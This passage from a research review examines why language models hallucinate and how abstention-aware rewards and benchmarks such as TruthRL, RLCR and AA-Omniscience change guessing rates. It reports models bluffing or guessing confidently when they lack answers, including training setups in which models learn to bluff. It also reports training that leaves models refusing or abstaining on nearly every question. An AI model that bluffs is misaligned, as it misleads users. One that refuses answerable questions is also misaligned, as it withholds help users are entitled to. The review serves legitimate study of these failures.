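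| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B → version distilled from R1 | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B → version distilled from R1 | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that went through both stages were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests. Those that went through only one stage mostly did worse. R1 therefore answers more questions correctly from memory than V3, although it adds more unsupported details to summaries.

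These figures measure accuracy, and Yao and colleagues did not separate wrong answers from abstentions. Some failures were neither, such as when one model trained only by reinforcement learning was asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon* and repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space, never giving an answer. Yao and colleagues found such repetition in 15% to 18% of that model's failures, compared with about 6% for a model that had both training stages. In another case, a model gave the name Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but answered Fred Hager. Such mismatches made up under 5% of failures in every model they examined, so most of the errors must have other causes.

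The evidence is against loss of knowledge as a general explanation. Yao and colleagues measured how much training had changed the models' parameters. DeepMath-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning, had changed less than any other model they measured, yet its TriviaQA accuracy fell 20 points. A two-stage model from the GLM family had changed nearly 300 times as much and did better than its base model. DeepMath-Zero seems more likely to have kept the facts but become worse at producing them.

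Calibration followed the same pattern as accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 14.6 to 12.0 points in the GLM model, but grew from 11.4 to 15.6 in DeepMath-Zero and from 11.0 to 18.3 in Qwen3-14B, which learned only from examples. Yao and colleagues also argue that the one-stage models lost their internal signs of uncertainty. This claim is less convincing because nearly all the reported scores for detecting those signs are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests a mistake in the paper.

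The comparison can't show that a missing stage caused the losses. Yao and colleagues used models that others had released, and acknowledge that they did not control the data or the amount of training. The two-stage models include companies' flagship products, which probably received more post-training of other kinds, while several of the remaining models came from research projects in mathematics. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the finding but says the effect of complete training is still debated.

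### Reasoning on and off in the same model

A reasoning model differs from the model it was built on in its training as well as its reasoning, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of each. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that eight reasoning models that work with images hallucinated more than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. It attributed this to reasoning because the difference appeared at two model sizes. This rules out size as the cause, but not the additional training that all eight had received.

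Some newer models let users switch reasoning on or off. In the Qwen3-32B comparison above, which used a single model, accuracy was higher with reasoning on. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, ran a similar test on two of Anthropic's Claude models. They described a small simulated world to the model, such as a map with rooms, doors and fires, and asked questions about it. Because a program keeps track of the world, it can mark every answer automatically. These are the shares of false answers:

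| Model | Reasoning | All questions | Reading the current scene | Predicting what an action will cause | Recognizing what the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 5.9% | 3.7% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 6.4% | 1.7% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 7.2% | 2.8% | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 7.7% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 1.1% |

With reasoning on, both models misread the scene less often but made more mistakes about what an action would cause, and the overall rate barely changed. Reasoning made no difference in the last column, which is the most relevant to o3 because it covers questions where the correct response may be that the answer can't be determined. However, the models were given all the available information, so the test doesn't show how reasoning affects guesses about half-remembered facts.

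*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on more than 60,000 nonexistent names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by combining parts of real ones. It counts any answer that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. The reasoning models tested often abstained less than smaller general-purpose models did. But these models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the additional hallucinations.

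Other reasoning models make fewer errors than their predecessors. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave roughly a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini. In its post on why models hallucinate, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning".

Some of these models therefore seem to have become worse because of how they were trained, not because they reason before answering. The best-supported cause is a reward that gives nothing for "I don't know". Song and colleagues made models refuse less often by training them with such a reward, then reversed most of the effect by changing the training problems and the reward. The evidence that distillation or skipping the worked examples increases hallucination is weaker, because Yao and colleagues did not train matched models by each route. Unrewarded abstention is a plausible explanation for o3, but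 confirming it would require training details that OpenAI has kept private.

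## Rewarding models for admitting ignorance

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, encourage guessing by scoring an admission of ignorance the same as a wrong answer, just as training does when it rewards only correct answers. They propose deducting points for errors. Other researchers have built similar penalties into training, and the small models they trained make far fewer errors but usually also give fewer correct answers.

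### Why guessing pays

On a right-or-wrong test, even a 1-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday scores more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model assigns any possible answer some chance of being correct, giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. If it assigns every answer no chance, guessing and abstaining tie. The proof also covers models that can search the web, which still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

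The proof covers what a test rewards, but not how much test scores influence training. OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that accuracy leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that developers may train on a benchmark's questions, which turns its marking into the reward, or may only use its scores to choose between finished models. New marking rules would affect which models developers choose, but would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark. Developers can also accept a slightly lower accuracy score, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often than o4-mini.

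### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues suggest adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p*/(1 − *p*) > *t*/(1 − *t*), or equivalently *p* > *t*. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and abstain otherwise.

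For *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 0.5/0.5, or 1 point, so the total is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, the net score *a* − *e*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper prints 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds. The table shows what happens to an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of the answer | Better choice |
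|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.47 | Answer |
| 0.5 (net score) | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies a common version to language models, deducting 1/(*N* − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with *N* options. With four options the penalty is 1/3 of a point, so the threshold for answering is only 25%. Blind guessing scores the same as abstaining on average, but a model that can rule out one option should guess.

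Kalai and colleagues want testers to tell the model the threshold, *t*, because different uses call for different thresholds. If the model isn't told, one that abstains often scores better under a high penalty and one that rarely abstains scores better under a low penalty, so neither is better in general. A model that is told the threshold could be the best at every value of *t*. Testers could then vary *t* and check whether the model abstains more as *t* rises and whether its remaining answers are accurate enough. They call this "behavioral calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it.

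*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and deliberately doesn't give them the scoring rule. A wrong answer loses 4 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. This measures how the products behave as sold, which matters to a buyer. But a low score could mean either that a product is poor at estimating whether its answers are correct or that its maker chose a lower threshold.

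### How popular benchmarks mark "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks. Two of them, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are influential tests with their own leaderboards, and the rest come from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which each combine several tests. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics tests, and SWE-bench, which gives a code fix that fails its checks the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix.

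The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to rate answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can score lower than a partly invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far models' confidence differs from their accuracy, but its main score is accuracy.

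The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. A year after the survey, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that none of the four dominant benchmarks it examined rewarded abstention. Some newer tests do penalize errors, including AA-Omniscience and *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which gives AI agents 230 financial tasks. *AgenticFinBench* scores how well each response completes the task, then deducts points for hallucinated claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in the Pi agent software, lost 7.6 points and fell from first place to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex, lost 0.3 points and rose from fifth to first. Neighboring places can be too close to separate reliably, but the penalty clearly changes how these two compare.

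OpenAI argues that new tests of this kind won't change much while hundreds of others reward guessing. This is plausible if developers pay most attention to the established benchmarks, but nobody has tested whether changing them would make new models hallucinate less.

### A reward with three outcomes

The simplest way to use the penalty in training is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions.

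The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average. If the model abstains once and gives one wrong answer, both score −1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so the model learns no preference between them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. Over the course of training, abstentions became less common in groups that included some correct answers.

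The researchers trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others, both from memory and with retrieved documents. These are averages over the four sets, with correct answers before the slash and wrong ones after it:

| Model and source of answers | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, memory | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
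| Llama 3.1 8B, memory | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

Models trained with the three-way reward gave 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than models trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. They gave at most 4 fewer correct answers than before training, and Llama with documents gave 7 more. The three-way reward's effect on CRAG errors was similar whichever of three language models graded the answers.

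Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so if abstaining earns *b*, answering is better only when *p* exceeds (1 + *b*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with documents. The threshold, the share of correct answers and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
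|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 errors per hundred questions but lost 1.1 correct answers. Raising it again to 0.5 avoided only 3.6 more errors and lost another 6.1 correct answers. The first answers withheld are almost certainly wrong, and after that each avoided error means losing more correct answers.

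The paper recommends a reward of 0 because it gives the highest net score, but net score has a threshold of 50% built in. If each error loses 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best. The better choice for a developer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method they call RLCR. If the model states a confidence *q*, and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

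*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure long used for weather forecasts. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives a reward of 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, or −0.27 on average. Stating 30% gives an average of 0.09. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, stating *p* as the confidence gives the highest average reward, which is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

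Not every scoring rule for forecasts has this second property. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, a model that is 30% sure of its answer and says so would average −0.31, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

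| | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Gap on those sets | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |

With this method, the model gave about one fewer correct answer per hundred on HotpotQA and, on average, no fewer elsewhere. The method didn't reduce the error rate by itself, because the model still answered every question. To avoid errors, a developer has to withhold answers below some confidence threshold, which works better the more reliably wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer on HotpotQA, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on correctness alone.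 Despite this improvement, many wrong answers would still pass any useful threshold.

### Rewards checked against retrieved text

Both methods need questions with known answers, and a request for a biography or a long explanation doesn't have one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead retrieves documents related to each response and checks the response against them. The reward is 1 if the documents support everything in the response and 0 if they don't.

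The aim is to make errors less likely while keeping correct answers and appropriate admissions of ignorance. A reward for avoiding errors does little to favor a correct answer over "I don't know", so the training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. This penalty, known as a KL term, helps preserve correct answers the model already gives. The model could become evasive if the penalty is too weak, or keep its old errors if it is too strong.

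A response with even one unsupported claim earns no point, so this method targets the share of responses that contain an error. A model can't make up for an invented date by adding ten safe facts, as it could if the reward were the share of supported claims. It can still improve its chances of earning the point by writing less. The reward also depends on the search, because a true claim may be marked unsupported if it is missing from the retrieved documents.

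### Models that abstain too much

*KARL* (2026) says that earlier methods of teaching abstention often cause excessive refusals and lower accuracy. One example, tested in the *TruthRL* experiments, is R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues did. When Qwen answered from memory, R-Tuning reduced its errors to 11.3%, slightly below the 12.9% under the three-way reward, but left only 9.8% of answers correct, compared with 18.6%. Excessive refusal is therefore partly due to the training method.

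Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. Granite-3.3-2B answered every question and got 49% right when the penalty for abstaining was half a point, but it abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3 points. With the same reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions, and its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, leaving about 49% correct. On open-ended questions, the training failed to teach the models to abstain because they said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

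Once a model abstains on everything, GRPO can't easily train it to answer again. Every response in a group then earns the same reward, so none is better than average and the model gets no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse, argues that the KL term can fail to prevent it, and calls the result a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The *TruthRL* models didn't collapse, so penalizing errors doesn't always cause this problem.

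The fix in *Abstention as an Action* is similar to RLCR but gives correctness more weight than the confidence score. This could matter because RLCR rewards a weak model very little for improving. RLCR's average reward is *p*², where *p* is the model's chance of being correct, so a model that improves from 1% to 10% correct gains only about 0.01 points, compared with 0.09 under a plain reward for correctness.

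*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. It estimates the model's chance *p* of answering correctly and gives about 1 − *p* for abstaining. A model with an 80% chance therefore earns 0.8 on average by answering and about 0.2 by abstaining, while one with a 10% chance earns 0.1 on average by answering and about 0.9 by abstaining. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains too often across a batch of questions. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to each question's difficulty, without a penalty set by hand.

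The reward needed to keep a model honest may also depend on its ability. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models on logic problems and varied the reward for honest success relative to the reward for bluffing. Honesty broke down near a ratio of 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's success rate before training. By this rule, a model that solves 66% of the problems needs a ratio of about 1.5, and one that solves 86% needs about 1.2. Some models trained with ratios just below the threshold began to bluff, then became honest again as they got better at the problems. The same ratio could therefore keep a capable model honest while teaching a weaker one to bluff.

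### Whether a threshold carries over to other questions

A model may learn to abstain on a particular kind of question without learning to judge its own knowledge. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the factual questions used in training. The R-Tuning version of Llama abstained on 91% of them and got 2% right, while the original model got 83% right. The version trained with the three-way reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right, so it did not simply learn to decline more often.

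The threshold carried over less well to MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. The three-way reward implies a threshold of 50%, so at least half of the attempted answers should be correct, but both models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, with and without documents. Without documents, only about a third of Llama's attempts were correct. Its error rate still fell from 65% to 16% of all questions, but under the training reward it would have scored higher by declining every question. RLCR also transferred only partly, with a confidence gap of 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 points on unfamiliar question sets.

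A fixed penalty also trains the model for only one threshold, but a hospital and a quiz app may need different ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier project trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper instead trains one model to follow a threshold stated in the request, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It reports finer control over the threshold, calibration competitive with other methods, and largely intact general abilities. The model must still correctly judge how likely it is to be right on unfamiliar questions.

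### Whether users prefer confident answers

Developers may also worry that people will choose a chatbot that always answers. The evidence is mostly indirect. For example, reward models tend to favor confident answers, and WildBench gives low marks to unhelpful ones. Training a model on such preferences could undo earlier training to abstain. But raters comparing two answers may not know which is wrong, and they don't suffer the consequences of relying on it.

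Kalai and colleagues note that outside exams, someone who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed. They add that a model can express uncertainty without refusing to answer, by hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. Stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as in their example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. A developer could hide the probability and use it to decide whether to show the answer, with a higher threshold for drug doses than for film trivia.

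## Short factual questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and the conditional hallucination rate separately, which shows the tradeoff in models on the market between giving more correct answers and giving fewer wrong ones. By March 2026 it covered more than 200 models. The leading companies' models have mostly become more accurate, but their tendency to guess has both risen and fallen, and these shifts explain most of the sharpest changes in error rates.

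### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these fields partly because together they account for 44% of US wages.

A program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revises or deletes the poor ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because the answer depends on one particular source rather than on knowledge of Python.

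Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. This may exaggerate later progress, because the filter keeps some questions that those models missed but could have answered on another try, which gives newer models an advantage over them. TruthfulQA had the same problem with GPT-3. Newer models' more recent training data should matter less, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025.

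The prompt instructs the models to give only the answer and says that it is better to admit not knowing than to get it wrong. It doesn't include the explicit penalty for wrong answers or the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose, so each model applies its own threshold for answering.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. It is strict about some details, marking "1.5" incorrect if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. It is more lenient about hedging. One model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under its instructions, the grader counts this as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. SimpleQA's grader would probably mark a similar answer as incorrect.

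These grades are used to calculate accuracy (*a*), the conditional hallucination rate (*h*) and the net score (*a* − *e*). Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English and rely heavily on American and British sources, and that GPT-5's wording might favor related models.

### Scores from November 2025 to September 2026

At launch, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, although it answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5. Its conditional rate was 48%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. General ability did not predict these results well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which does better on most other tests.

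The table shows the leaders at launch and on three later dates, all on the first version of the test. The later figures come from Jackson and colleagues' online leaderboard.

| Date | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| 4 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
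| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20 (second version), 17% |
| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

The first version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had a conditional rate of 22% on Jackson and colleagues' April leaderboard, lower than that of any model on the March leaderboard. This is the same as a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%. Both rates exclude the questions the model answered correctly, so 78% is not the share of its answers that were right.

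MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest conditional rate in September. Other models of about that size answered less than 10% of the questions correctly in March, so MiniCPM5-1B probably declined to answer nearly all of the questions.

Claude Fable 5.1 made fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus, although it was less likely to decline when it didn't have the correct answer. On Jackson and colleagues' September leaderboard, Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43 (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong), so it must have answered about 24% wrongly. That is about 73% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Opus still answered more questions wrongly overall, about 31%, because it answered far fewer correctly.

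Small differences between scores from different dates mean little. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, and by March it was 16. Grok 4's accuracy went from 39% to 41%. Jackson and colleagues found that repeated runs gave nearly identical net scores, so the cause was probably not random variation between runs but a change in something else, such as the grader, the questions or the models the companies provide under those names.

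### Splitting a change into knowledge and abstention

Since *e* = (1 − *a*) × *h*, the following formula divides a change in the error rate into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the conditional rate:

change in *e* = −(change in *a*) × (mean *h*) + (1 − mean *a*) × (change in *h*)

Each mean averages the old and new models' values. The means are needed because the effect of one change depends on the other. For example, extra knowledge prevents more errors in a model that always guesses than in one that usually abstains. Using means avoids having to decide which change came first, and the two parts add up exactly to the total.

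The March leaderboard's figures are precise enough to apply this to successive models, all with reasoning switched on. The last two columns are in percentage points of all questions.

| Models compared | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Error rate | Part due to accuracy | Part due to conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 39% → 56% | 87% → 91% | 53% → 40% | −15.1 | +1.9 |
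| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | 91% → 50% | 40% → 22% | +0.5 | −18.2 |
| o1 → o3 | 35% → 38% | 69% → 87% | 45% → 54% | −2.9 | +11.3 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 38% → 44% | 51% → 80% | 32% → 45% | −4.1 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3 Codex | 44% → 52% | 80% → 87% | 45% → 42% | −6.7 | +3.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% → 32% | 29% → 47% | 22% → 32% | −3.8 | +13.7 |

Google's two updates reduced errors in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but guessed slightly more readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many correctly as Gemini 3 Pro and guessed far less. It also abstained selectively. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld the same number of extra answers at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 55%.

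In the other four comparisons, both accuracy and the conditional rate rose. Three of the newer models also gave more wrong answers overall. The fourth, GPT-5.3 Codex, gave fewer than GPT-5.2 because its accuracy rose enough to offset the extra guessing.

Part of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is due to GPT-5.2 running at a higher reasoning effort (a setting for how long a model thinks before it answers). But even at medium effort, GPT-5.2 had a conditional rate of 61%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 at high effort.

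The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an older model, had the lowest error rate of any OpenAI model on the March leaderboard. It answered 20% of the questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, and it declined or only partly answered the other half.

OpenAI's next large improvement came with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's conditional rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. The announcement doesn't give the accuracies, but a third-party site that collects benchmark scores lists them as 59.4% for Sol and 62.6% for Astra, with conditional rates of 92.2% and 51.3%. If these are right, Astra's net score is about 43, which fits its scores of 43 and 44 at other effort settings on the September leaderboard.

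Based on the third-party figures, errors fell from about 37% to 19% of all questions. Higher accuracy accounts for about 2 points of the fall and the lower conditional rate for 16, so guessing less explains nearly nine tenths of it. This share depends little on the exact accuracies. It stays between 85% and 90% if accuracy rose by 4 points, or if both accuracies were 10 points lower.

### Reasoning switched on and off

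The leaderboard also lists some models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Conditional rate, off → on | Error rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% → 38% | 90% → 51% | 64% → 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% → 46% | 76% → 61% | 42% → 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% → 33% | 93% → 82% | 71% → 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% → 44% | 61% → 80% | 43% → 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 48% → 65% | 37% → 42% |
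| GLM-4.6 | 21% → 27% | 66% → 95% | 52% → 69% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all six models, although a few others on the leaderboard showed no gain. Its effect on guessing varied. Reasoning halved GPT-5.1's error rate but slightly raised GPT-5.2's, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't in itself make a model guess. The extra reasoning may lead some models to abstain when they lack the answer and others to give a plausible guess.

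More reasoning effort can also make a model guess more. Raising GPT-5's effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 37% to 41% and its conditional rate from 76% to 82%. A company can therefore change a published hallucination rate by choosing a different effort setting for the test.

### Why the conditional rate is not a pure measure of willingness to guess

Each model's conditional rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly, so the set of questions differs between models. This makes it hard to treat accuracy as a measure of what a model knows and the conditional rate as a separate measure of how honest or careful it is.

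Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 about unfamiliar subjects, and answers 30 about familiar subjects wrongly. Its conditional rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't answer correctly, is 30/60, or 50%. Suppose its successor follows the same rule for when to answer but has learned the answers to 20 of the questions the first model declined. It declines 10 and still gets 30 wrong, so its rate is 30/40, or 75%. If it had instead learned the answers to 20 of the questions the first model got wrong, its rate would be 10/40, or 25%.

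The successor is equally willing to guess in both cases, but the formula would show a change. In the first case, it would add 12.5 points for knowledge and subtract 12.5 for guessing. This could explain part of the pattern in which accuracy and the conditional rate rise together, because wider knowledge makes more names familiar, and models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes attempt a question because they recognize a name in it, even when they lack the answer. It is unlikely to explain the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two had nearly equal accuracy, so unless their knowledge differs greatly, they failed on much the same questions.

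Accuracy, too, reflects more than knowledge, because a model that guesses more often, as o3 did compared with o1, will get some guesses right.

A better comparison would check how often each model abstains on the questions that neither answers correctly. Jackson and colleagues have published 600 of their questions, so outsiders could do this for any two models they can still access.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower conditional rates. This agrees with Li's finding that factual recall depends mainly on size, and suggests that abstention depends more on training than on size.

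### The same models on SimpleQA

OpenAI has published SimpleQA results for several models on the March leaderboard. GPT-5 mini appears in those results as gpt-5-thinking-mini. For o4-mini, the table uses the later of OpenAI's two sets of figures.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: error rate | SimpleQA: conditional rate | AA-Omniscience: accuracy | AA-Omniscience: error rate | AA-Omniscience: conditional rate |
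|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 83% | 35% | 45% | 69% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 41% | 54% |

Results on both tests changed in the same direction. From o1 to o3, the error rate rose by 7 points on SimpleQA and 8 on AA-Omniscience because o3 guessed more. The AA-Omniscience result is useful confirmation from outside OpenAI. From o4-mini to GPT-5 mini, accuracy fell slightly on both tests, while the error rate fell by 49 points on SimpleQA and 19 on AA-Omniscience. According to the formula, both decreases in the error rate are due entirely to the conditional rate.

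The size of the change can therefore depend heavily on the test. The first three models guessed less on AA-Omniscience, perhaps because its prompt encourages them to admit ignorance, but GPT-5 mini guessed more, possibly in part because the table uses its high effort setting. At medium effort, its conditional rate on AA-Omniscience was 42%. SimpleQA also contains some wrong reference answers, which *SimpleQA Verified* tries to correct, so small changes in SimpleQA accuracy are hard to interpret.

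### The revised leaderboard in November 2026

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest conditional rate. Entries marked "about" or given as limits are calculated from the published scores.

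| Model | Correct | Wrong | Conditional rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | about 2–4% | 4% | 46 at most |

Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found that scores were 0.2 points lower on the public ones, on average. Training on the public questions might be expected to raise scores on them, so this is good evidence against widespread memorization, though an average could hide a few exceptions.

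Gemini 4 Carbon's result is very different from those of the models at launch, when the model with the best net score got about 31% of the questions wrong. The table also shows why the model with the lowest conditional rate isn't necessarily the most useful. Carbon gives at least 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Argon, and only a few more wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models and gives accuracy twice the weight of one minus the conditional rate. A model that declined every question would therefore earn a third of the available credit, the same as a model that answered every question and got half right.

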